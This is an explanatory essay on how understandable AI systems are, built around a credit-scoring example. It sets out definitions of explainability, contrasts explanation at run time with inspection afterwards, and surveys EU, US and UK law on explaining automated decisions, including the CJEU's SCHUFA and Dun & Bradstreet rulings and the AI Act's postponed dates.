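# Perspicuity of AI systems: explanation at run time and inspection after the fact

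## What perspicuity means and when it is needed

A computing system is perspicuous if people can understand what they need to know about how it behaves. Perspicuity covers explainability, transparency, traceability, interpretability and related ideas. Researchers in computer science, law, psychology and philosophy study it because software now contributes to decisions about credit, jobs, medical treatment and traffic, and the people who run the software or are affected by it often cannot tell why it did what it did. Most current research concerns artificial intelligence (AI), though ordinary programs can be just as hard to understand.

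Suppose a self-employed decorator asks her bank for €15,000 to replace her van. The bank feeds her data into a scoring system bought from a software company, which estimates her risk of default at 9 per cent. The bank's limit is 6 per cent, so the clerk sees a recommendation to refuse the loan and follows it. Fourteen months later, an auditor arrives because several applicants from the same part of town have complained.

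The clerk needs to know, while the applicant is sitting across the desk, whether to rely on this score. That depends on whether the system read her irregular income correctly and whether the data behind it included many people who earn their living that way. The applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether the bank had its facts right, and whether there is anything she can change or dispute. The auditor, who at first has little interest in her as an individual, wants to know whether the system treated comparable applicants alike, which version was running that day, what the clerk saw, and whether the clerk had any real chance to decide otherwise. A single document is unlikely to serve all three.

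### The black box and the people around it

The scoring system is built around a model, which here means a mathematical function. Using records of past loans, a computer adjusted the function's internal numbers until its outputs fitted what the borrowers had done. Nobody wrote a rule about decorators. People often call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute for AI research, lists credit approval, medical diagnosis and factory quality control as fields where people need to see more of how a system works so that they can interpret and question its results.

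A system can be a black box because it is complex or because it is secret. Even someone with full access to the credit model may be unable to say why it produced 9 per cent, because the model is so complex. The computer scientist Holger Hermanns gives an example of secrecy in an interview, Hermanns and Steffen (2025), *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*. The owner of an electric bike owns its charger but not the software in the charger, and has no right to look at that software. If it began to charge less well once the warranty ran out, the owner would have no way of finding out. Hermanns wants a legal right to inspect such software. That might be enough for the charger, but the credit model would still be just as complex after the secrecy was removed.

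The people around the box have different roles. The provider, here the software company, develops a system or puts its own name to it. The deployer, here the bank, uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring system is both. The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The applicant is the affected person. The auditor is an inspector, a term that also covers public authorities, court experts, accident investigators and the provider's own engineers when they examine a system after the fact.

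The clerk's role is less certain. He is an overseer if the bank has told him to supervise the system and given him authority to disregard, override or stop it. If he merely reads out what is on the screen, he is a user. The distinction matters because, as Hermanns and Steffen discuss, one idea behind human oversight in the AI Act is that a qualified overseer can take on responsibility for the outcome, so that the usual insurance and compensation arrangements work again despite the technology's faults. But it seems fair to hold the clerk responsible only if he could have known better, and that depends on what he could understand about the score.

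### A class of requirements

Engineers distinguish between what a system does and how well it does it. Computing a credit score is a function, while doing so quickly, securely and without crashing are quality attributes, also called non-functional requirements. *Towards Perspicuity Requirements* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2021) uses "perspicuity" to cover explainability, transparency, traceability, explicability, interpretability, understandability "and the like", and argues that these form a distinct class of quality attributes with its own requirements and difficulties. It calls for perspicuity on legal, societal and moral grounds, and for the sake of consistency within requirements engineering, the discipline of establishing and writing down what a system must achieve.

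The last reason has some force. A bank that orders a scoring system will specify its response time and security, and someone will test both before the bank pays. If nobody specifies what a clerk must be able to understand, nobody will test it. *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context* (Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO 25010, the international standard for software quality, did not yet include explainability when researchers reviewed quality requirements for machine learning in 2022.

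The umbrella term covers different qualities, and a system can have one without the others. The bank could be transparent by publishing its model and training data, yet keep no record of what happened to the decorator on that Tuesday and give her no explanation she could follow. Authors also disagree about how the terms relate. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) treats explainability and interpretability as synonyms and as part of transparency, which in its account contributes to traceability and auditability (both of which generally need logs) and ultimately to accountability. Others separate interpretability from explainability. The umbrella term is useful mainly because it stops an organisation from assuming that meeting one of these demands meets them all. To know what to build, an engineer needs a definition of the particular quality, and explainability has the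 best-developed one.

### Explainable to whom, and about what?

Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, started from the observation that people who demand explainability often leave it unclear what they are demanding. Their answer was a definition with blanks in it. In the form in which Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, restate it, it has two steps:

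- A piece of information E is an explanation of X with respect to an aspect Y, for a target group G in a context C, if processing E in C makes any representative member of G understand X with respect to Y.
- A system S is explainable in that respect, for G in C, if and only if some means M can produce such an E in C.

X is the explanandum, the thing that needs explaining. In the clerk's case, S is the scoring system, X is the recommendation to refuse, and Y is what pushed the risk above the bank's limit. G is the bank's loan clerks, with the usual training. C is an interview at the counter with ten minutes left and a customer waiting. M might be a panel in the software that lists the factors with the most weight. The system is explainable in this respect if a typical clerk who reads the panel under those conditions comes to understand why the score was high.

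For the applicant, S and X stay the same, but Y becomes what she could correct or do differently, G becomes bank customers without technical training, and C becomes reading a letter at home, with plenty of time and nobody to ask. M may be the clerk himself, if he writes the letter. For the auditor, X also changes, from one recommendation to fourteen months of refusals. Y is whether an applicant's district, or something correlated with it, affected the result, C is several weeks with the bank's files, and M is probably the auditor's own statistical software together with an engineer from the provider. The question "Is this system explainable?" therefore can't be answered without specifying these variables, because the same system may be explainable to the auditor but not to the clerk.

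*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), a slightly earlier paper by two of the same authors, contains much of this already, and its example shows why G matters. A car's navigation system takes the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction, for no visible reason. It does so because of a radio message about an accident. An engineer could find that message in the log, but the log explains nothing to the average driver. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident presents the same information in a different form and explains the detour at once. The definition refers to a "representative member" so that the symbol still counts as an explanation even if one driver cannot read maps.

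An obvious objection is that the definition pushes all the difficulty into the word "understand". Bohlender and Köhl accept this but reply that psychologists at least have ways of studying understanding. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), who built a similar definition after reviewing 229 papers, also see it as an advantage that questionnaires and usability tests can measure understanding. But people can feel that they have understood when they have not, and acting correctly does not prove that they have. An engineer who receives a finished repair can install it without understanding the fault, and a clerk who has learnt to override every recommendation with a red flag beside it may be right quite often without knowing why.

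### What the 2026 revision changed

Leue and colleagues compared four published definitions and proposed a merged one. They say it departs from all the earlier work by distinguishing the system that explains from the system that needs explaining, and by giving each its own context. In their example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee at the terminal of a smart coffee machine and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the order failed because the machine was cleaning itself. The app is the system that explains the machine, and Bob gets the explanation at a different time and place from the failed order.

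This claim to novelty is somewhat overstated. Bohlender and Köhl already allowed another system or a human expert to produce the explanation, and they counted a printed manual as a valid case. *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) also allowed an external system or a domain expert. The second context does seem to be new, and it is useful. The decorator was refused at a bank counter, under one version of the model, with certain data on the screen. The auditor's explanation of that refusal is produced in an office fourteen months later. A single C cannot represent that gap, which causes most of the trouble in examining past decisions. Separating the two systems also helps, because it makes clear that the explaining system can be wrong about the other one. An explanation's faithfulness is the extent to which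 it reports what actually produced the output.

Leue and colleagues also make the aspect Y part of X. They add a goal, which suits the loan example because the clerk wants to decide and the applicant wants to contest. They relax one condition, so that an explanation need only contribute to understanding, not produce all of it. They tighten another by requiring, in the final version of the definition, that the information be "provably correct" and measurably help the recipient.

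Provable correctness is the doubtful part of the new definition. The definition requires the explanation to be deduced from models of the system (descriptions such as architecture diagrams and protocols) that someone has proved correct. This is at least imaginable for a coffee machine built from a specification, but a credit model fitted to old loans has no such specification. Leue and colleagues also concede that models of a system's surroundings always idealise. They admit that correctness is not strictly necessary for something to be an explanation, and say they included it because explanations built on false information are undesirable. Read strictly, the new wording would mean that nobody has ever explained a machine-learned credit decision. It seems better to keep the 2019 definition, add the second system and the second context, and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that someone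 has to check.

### Design time, run time and inspection time

The auditor's late arrival shows that it also matters when people need to understand a system. The usual way of dividing up these times comes from the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC), which Saarland University in Saarbrücken and the Technical University of Dresden run with several research institutes. Hermanns, its first spokesperson, had been working on perspicuity since about 2016. In the interview with Steffen, he returns to a case that did not involve AI. Car makers had equipped diesel vehicles with software that worked against the interests of buyers and the public, and the software was so complex that its workings stayed hidden. Some seven years after the scandal broke, courts were still trying to establish what the software did.

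The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded the centre since January 2019. The centre was founded on the view, set out in CPEC's *Research*, that present-day systems compute and pass on results with no built-in way of accounting for them. According to the DFG's project record, *TRR 248*, one group of researchers produces "explications", formal structures that capture why a system behaves as it does, and another turns these into explanations people can understand. The accident message relates to the map symbol in roughly the same way. A project on law and psychology joined in 2023 and deals specifically with run time and inspection time. According to TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026), the DFG approved a third and last period of funding in November 2026, worth about €13 million for 2027 to 2030. The centre then had around a hundred researchers.

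TU Dresden's *CPEC* divides the life of a system into design time, when people specify, build and test it; run time, when it operates and people can still accept, change or stop what it produces; and inspection time, when someone examines an output, a failure or a complaint afterwards. According to *CPEC*, opacity keeps designers from foreseeing side effects, which then appear as risks during use. Afterwards, it keeps investigators from finding the cause, so nobody can properly say who is accountable.

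A system that acts in a changing environment cannot be fully understood at design time, because its makers cannot model every circumstance in advance. This is the starting point of CPEC's *C6*, a project on planning under time pressure. The scoring system has a milder form of the same problem, since someone will eventually apply who resembles nobody in the old records. The overseer has to deal with what the designers could not settle, and the inspector, who works under very different conditions, has to deal with what the overseer misses.

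| | Run time | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The overseer; also the affected person, while the decision is still open | An auditor, authority, court expert, accident investigator or the provider's engineers, often after a complaint |
| About what | One output, and whether it should stand | What happened, why, whether it happened to others, and who answers for it |
| With what access | The live case and the person concerned, but only as much of the system as the interface shows | Stored records and, with luck, the same version of the model, its code and its documents; the original situation has gone |
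| How much time | Seconds in a car, minutes at a bank counter | Weeks, sometimes years |
| What action can follow | Accept the output, override it, ask for more information, stop the system | Correct the decision, compensate, impose a penalty, repair or withdraw the system |
| What standard of proof applies | Usually no formal one; a well-founded doubt is enough to hold an output back | That of the forum: a fault that engineers can reproduce, or evidence that satisfies a court |

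The last row has practical consequences. If the clerk doubts a sound score, the applicant waits a day longer. If the auditor wrongly finds that the bank discriminated, the bank may pay a penalty for something it did not do. A rough indication of which factors mattered can therefore be good enough for the clerk, even if it would be useless in court. The auditor's more careful analysis would reach the clerk long after the applicant had left. Inspectors also need the right expertise as well as time. Germany's motor transport authority had years to look at the diesel cars, and its experts could measure exhaust gases, but in Hermanns's judgement they knew too little about analysing software for fraud on that scale.

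Run time lasts as long as someone can still change the outcome, since that is what matters to the people involved. It can therefore continue after the output appears. The clerk's panel belongs to run time because he can still approve the application. The applicant's letter does too if it reaches her while the bank is willing to reconsider, but it belongs to inspection time once the bank has closed the file. The term "post hoc" does not mark this distinction. Leue and colleagues sort explanations by whether they come before, during or after the event, so a panel that appears one second after the score counts as "post-hoc", as does the audit. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* uses "post hoc" as another name for a local explanation, one that concerns a single output rather than the whole system.

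With AI agents, programs that plan and carry out work in many steps, run time and inspection time can overlap within a single task. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) divides the oversight of agents into real-time monitoring, steering and post-hoc auditing, and the first two belong to run time in the sense used here. If an agent sends an email at its third step, it cannot take the email back later. Inspection time has then begun for that email, but the overseer can still stop the steps that the agent has yet to take.

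## What the law requires to be explained, to whom and when

The decorator, her bank and the auditor all have some legal claim to information about the 9 per cent score, but the claims come from different laws, which require different information at different times. Two laws matter most in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about people and gives the decorator rights. The AI Act of 2024 gives her a further right and also obliges the software company to inform the bank, which needs that information to explain the system. Inspectors such as the auditor rely mostly on separate duties to keep records and hand them over.

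| Duty | Who owes it to whom | When | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation using the data, to the person concerned | On collecting the data, or within a month if the data come from elsewhere | That automated decisions take place, their logic and their likely consequences | Applies |
| GDPR Article 15 | The same | On request, normally within a month | The same items, for data already in use | Applies |
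| GDPR Article 22(3) | The same | After an automated decision | A human review, a hearing and a chance to contest | Applies |
| AI Act Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Before use | What the system can and cannot do, and how to read its outputs | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | On request, after a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies, with almost no practical effect yet |

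### The applicant's rights under the GDPR

The GDPR puts its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the bank. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that Articles 13, 14 and 15 use substantively the same words. They require the controller to tell people that it makes automated decisions, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about what the processing is likely to mean for them.

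Each article applies at a different time, which limits what this information can contain. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the applicant, before any score exists. The bank can then describe how it scores self-employed people in general, but not why it will refuse her. Article 14 covers data that the bank obtains elsewhere, such as from a credit agency. Article 15 lets her request access at any time, so it is the only one of the three that can cover a past refusal. The bank normally has a month to answer, and up to three for a complex request. Its answer will therefore reach her at inspection time, unless it keeps the application open that long.

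Article 22 in principle prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) records its nickname, the "Kafka provision". A bank may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the outcome. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who describes this as a version of "algorithmic due process".

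The word "solely" in Article 22 also affects the duty to explain the logic, which certainly covers solely automated decisions but may not cover others. A bank could therefore try to avoid the duty by having a clerk act on the score and arguing that the clerk makes the decision.

### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of that loophole on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the weights of the factors as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

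The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient draws strongly on it when making, performing or ending a contract. It reasoned that otherwise the applicant might not get the information from anyone, because the duty to provide it would fall on the bank, which usually doesn't have it, and not on the agency, which does.

CDBF's *Automated individual decision*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, summarises the judgment as holding that a scoring company makes an automated decision when it conducts a credit check. This is slightly too broad because it leaves out what the recipient does with the score. If a lender treats the score as one document among many and regularly lends despite a poor score, the scoring company's calculation is not an automated decision.

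The decorator's bank runs the scoring system itself, so her case differs from SCHUFA's, but the same test seems to apply. If the bank's clerks depart from the recommendation only twice in a thousand applications, they draw strongly on it, and a clerk's signature changes little. The judgment sets no percentage, but if they depart from it in one case out of five and can say why, the bank has a respectable argument that people decide. Somewhat perversely, the more seriously a bank involves its staff, the less it owes the applicant under these articles, although she may find a refusal by a clerk and an opaque system just as puzzling as a fully automated one.

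### The refused phone contract

SCHUFA settled when the duty arises. In case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court considered what the controller then has to say. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an analysis published the week after the judgment, reports that CK's credit score was in fact good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

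CK went to the Austrian data protection authority. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, which recounts the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score and explained that the score gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the company had predicted CK's future behaviour. The ruling became final, but CK had to seek its enforcement. The Vienna court handling enforcement did not know exactly what the company had to produce, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union.

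According to CDBF, the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the data that had gone into the score, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company was also to list the scores that other people had received under the same rule, from six months before CK's own score to six months after it. CK could have used that list to check whether the company had really applied the rule it described, which would have been closer to an audit than to an explanation.

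The Court of Justice first compared the language versions of the GDPR, in which the word corresponding to "meaningful" varies in sense, and treated the meanings as complementary. It then turned to the GDPR's general rule that information must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Finally, it considered the purpose of the right of access, which in this setting is mainly to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to state their view and contest the decision, and nobody can contest a decision without understanding it. The Court concluded that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result.

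So it would not be enough to send CK the formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation, since neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. In terms of the 2019 definition of explainability, a formula might explain the score to Dun & Bradstreet's engineers, but the target group here is the company's data subjects, and the company must enable them to see which of their data it used and how. The Court added, in a passage that datenrecht.ch reproduces, that the complexity of the steps does not release the controller from its duty, so a bank can't defend itself by saying that its model is a black box.

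The judges also said it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in the data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ to produce a different output. The decorator might be told, "With three years of accounts instead of one, your estimated risk would have been 5 per cent, and we would have recommended the loan." *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* presents a counterfactual explanation as part of what the controller must provide, but the press release and the passage in datenrecht.ch say only that it could be a suitable way to provide the required explanation.

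A counterfactual alone may fall short of the main requirement. She could not learn from the sentence about three years of accounts that the bank also used her postcode, or that it recorded her income wrongly. The Court wanted the right of access to let people check whether their data are correct and whether the controller used the data lawfully. A list of the data and a plain account of how the system used them, with one or two counterfactuals, would come closer to meeting the judgment than either the list and account or the counterfactuals alone.

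The words "actually applied" also matter to engineers, though the Court was not writing about explanation software. If a panel shows plausible reasons for the score but not those that produced it, the explanation has low faithfulness. It might satisfy the decorator, but it would not describe the procedure the bank applied to her. The explanation must also be short and simple, and a short account of a complicated model has to leave things out. The judgment does not specify how much a controller may simplify before the account stops being true.

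### What happens to trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austria's data protection act supported this argument, since it excluded the right of access, as a rule, where an answer would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

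The Court instead required a controller that believes the information contains a trade secret, or protected data about other people, to give that information to the competent supervisory authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much of it the person may see. In the decorator's case, the secret would probably belong to the software company rather than the bank, but the ruling also covers third parties' secrets.

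Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, reads this as a resolution in principle in favour of data protection, but without a general duty to disclose algorithms. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls it only a first step, because consumers still have no direct entitlement to the protected material. That caution seems justified. The applicant may have to argue for disclosure of something she has never seen, and the officials who decide may lack the expertise to judge it, as Hermanns said of the authority that examined the diesel cars. The process also takes time, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that CK had been told too little and the CJEU's judgment on what would have been enough.

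### The dispute over a right to explanation

Before 2025, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The disagreement began because Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", while Article 22(3), which lists the safeguards for automated decisions, does not. Recitals help to interpret a law, but they cannot create a duty that its articles lack.

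Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi made the sceptical case in 2017, largely on the basis of timing. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR apply before the decision, when only a description of the system is possible. Article 15 uses the same wording and speaks of "envisaged" consequences. They argued that it should therefore also require a general description of how the system works, not the reasons for one result. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé also found a right in the GDPR, which they called a right to "legibility", as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* notes.

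In C-203/22, the Court ruled against the sceptics on their main point. It read Article 15 in light of its purpose and held that a person is entitled to an explanation of what the controller did with their data. Two of the sceptics, Wachter and Mittelstadt, had already proposed counterfactual explanations with Chris Russell as a way to inform people without opening the black box. CDBF cites that proposal in support of the Court's suggestion that controllers could tell people how different data would have changed the result.

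*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, written before the SCHUFA judgment, reports that many scholars doubted whether a right to explanation would be effective, since so many decisions are not "solely" automated. SCHUFA has narrowed that gap, but the right still does not cover decisions in which a clerk exercises real judgment. This limit is a choice, since the Council of Europe's revised data protection treaty, Convention 108, gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing whenever someone applies the results to them.

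The older text also calls the predecessor of Article 22 a "dead letter", because hardly anyone applied it. Article 22 itself now has some force. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects it with a fine of €825 million against Uber.

Another objection is that even an accurate explanation can be the wrong thing to ask for. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, using the example of credit scoring, finds the GDPR's language technical and argues that justification matters more than explanation. The decorator might learn exactly how her postcode raised the estimate and still want to know why a bank should be allowed to use postcodes. The duty the Court set out covers only how the postcode was used. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) responds by widening explanation to include any evidence that helps people understand how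 a decision was made. It adds that if a decision-maker cannot help people contest its decisions, it is doubtful whether it should automate them. This goes further than the Court did but serves the same purpose.

These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) still treated the package as a proposal on 23 November 2026. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects that the proposed Article 22 would let a company justify automation by pointing to how it had designed its own service.

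According to Mondaq's *EU Omnibus*, a less prominent part of the proposal would clarify that a controller may refuse an abusive access request or charge for it. One example of abuse is a request made for leverage. Someone who wants an explanation in order to contest a decision against them is seeking leverage in the ordinary sense, and C-203/22 protects that use. The final wording would have to distinguish such requests from abusive ones.

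### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act closes the gap that "solely" leaves in the GDPR by covering decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them. The system's use must be listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that this includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, so the bank's system qualifies. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

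She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the article as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). From the first, the decorator would learn whether the 6 per cent limit bound the clerk or merely advised him, which she may not learn under Article 15 of the GDPR. The second is vaguer. If "main elements" means only that her risk was 9 per cent and the limit 6, the bank can comply without examining how the system calculated the risk. If it includes what raised the risk, the bank needs much more information from its supplier. CDBF suggests that C-203/22 could help to interpret the article, which would favour the fuller reading.

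Article 86 does not cover the Annex III systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, and it does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, restricts the duty to explain. It also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* calls it cumulative with Article 22 of the GDPR, but that last condition means it is better understood as a fallback. The decorator would therefore rely on the GDPR if the bank's clerks rubber-stamp the score, and on Article 86 if they exercise judgment.

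Under the revised EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers also have the right to ask for a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a human review. The directive would not help the decorator, because she wants the van for her business and so is not borrowing as a consumer.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions with it. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight under Article 14. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups. A bank that read them before buying could find out that the model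 was trained on data from few self-employed borrowers.

Article 13 requires the provider to describe the system's technical means of explaining its outputs only "where applicable", so it does not plainly require a system to explain each score. The bank may owe the decorator a clear and meaningful explanation even if its supplier's system has no function for producing one. The sensible remedy is to require that function in the purchase contract, since the bank cannot easily add it afterwards.

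### The postponed dates, and whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*. As reasons for the postponement, the regulation's recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

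Article 13 is in Section 2 of Chapter III, so the delay covers it. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes the whole Act apply from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions, none of which covers Article 86. On the face of the text, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since that date.

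Article 86 applies to very little, however, because of Article 111(2). That provision applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that came onto the market or into service before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. "Operators" includes deployers, who bear the duty in Article 86. If the date for a credit scoring system is 2 December 2027, every such system in use in December 2026 is older than the date, so no bank using one can yet owe an explanation under Article 86.

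A lawyer for someone whose bank installed a new system in October 2026 might counter that Article 111(2) does not protect the bank, because Chapter III had already begun to apply. Section 4 of that chapter has applied since August 2025 and Section 5 since August 2026. The lawyer could add that the grace period exists to spare providers new certification and has nothing to do with an individual's right to an answer.

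The first of these points is weak. The recitals tie the grace period to the date when "the relevant provisions" begin to apply, and for high-risk systems those are the provisions in the postponed sections. Article 6(2), which makes an Annex III system high-risk, is also in a postponed section. The second point is more reasonable as policy, but Article 111(2) exempts operators from "this Regulation", not just from certification. Article 86 is best read as formally in force but of no use to affected people before December 2027.

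Even then its reach will grow slowly. According to the recitals, if one unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the date, further units of the same type and model also benefit, as long as the design stays unchanged. A bank could install the decorator's scoring system in a new branch in 2029 without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. It is unclear whether refitting the model to newer loans counts as a significant change in its design. This matters a great deal because lenders routinely refit such models. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

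Before the final vote, Soares (2026) reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, expected a hiring system marketed before December 2027 to stay outside the Act indefinitely unless someone altered it substantially. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned of an incentive to bring the riskiest systems to market early. In practice, the decorator's claim to an explanation therefore rests on the GDPR and on whether the clerk really made the decision.

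Article 86 has two further weaknesses. People may not know to ask for an explanation, because the duty to tell them that a high-risk system contributed to a decision about them is in Article 26, which is also delayed. The penalty for ignoring a request is also left largely to national law. Agent Liability EU puts it at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but Article 86 is not on the list of breaches to which that ceiling applies.

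### Lending in the United States and the law in Britain

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a clerk, a formula or both refused the loan, so a lender cannot avoid it by arguing that the decision was not "solely" automated.

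The required explanation is less detailed than in Europe. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of time in business" is enough. But the lender may not just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. It must give the reasons that actually affected the decision, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to credit. If the score came from a credit agency's report on a consumer, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and the key factors behind it.

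The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in 2022 that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse. The Court of Justice ruled similarly three years later. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the Bureau's guidance. But when a model has several hundred interacting inputs, choosing the four reasons that "actually mattered" is a technical problem, and two defensible methods may produce different reasons.

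In the United States the decorator would count as a small business, and the rules for small businesses are looser. If her annual revenue was no more than $1 million, the bank could tell her of the refusal orally, and could tell her about her right to written reasons when she applied. She would still probably learn something within weeks, whereas CK, who formally had the stronger right, was still in court after five years. But an American notice would not include which of her data the bank had used, or how the decision would have changed with different data.

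Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Article 22 prohibited significant automated decisions by default, whereas the new articles allow them in most cases and keep strict limits for sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, the organisation must give people information about the decisions it takes about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

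A decision counts as solely automated in Britain if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A clerk merely reading out what is on the screen is unlikely to count as meaningful involvement, so the British test may often lead to the same result as SCHUFA. Britain has also kept the right of access to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. British courts may take account of SCHUFA and C-203/22 when they interpret these words, but they do not have to follow either, because the Court of Justice decided both after Britain had left the EU. An applicant in Leeds who asks her bank how different data would have changed her score can cite the Court's suggestion, but a British court could decline to follow it.

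## The moral case for explanation and the objections to it

The decorator's legal claim to an explanation depends on where she lives and how much say the clerk had in the decision, but a moral claim would not. Philosophers have offered two main arguments for a moral claim. The first is that people who make decisions with the help of AI cannot be responsible for them without an explanation. The second is that the people affected need explanations to look after their own interests. Both arguments have critics, some of whom published in 2025 and 2026.

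### Explanation, justification and the means to contest

The bank might owe the decorator a causal explanation of what pushed the score up to 9 per cent. It might owe her a justification, meaning good reasons for refusing loans to people with her figures. Or it might owe her the means to contest the refusal, such as access to her data and a hearing with someone who can change the result.

She could receive any one of these without the others. If the software had dropped a zero from her income, a full account of the cause would show that the refusal was unjustified. A bank may have excellent reasons for its lending rules but not disclose them. Vredenburgh (2022) observes in *The Right to Explanation* that a right of appeal is of little use to someone who can't tell whether she has grounds for appeal, and that an explanation cannot overturn a decision if nobody will hear the appeal.

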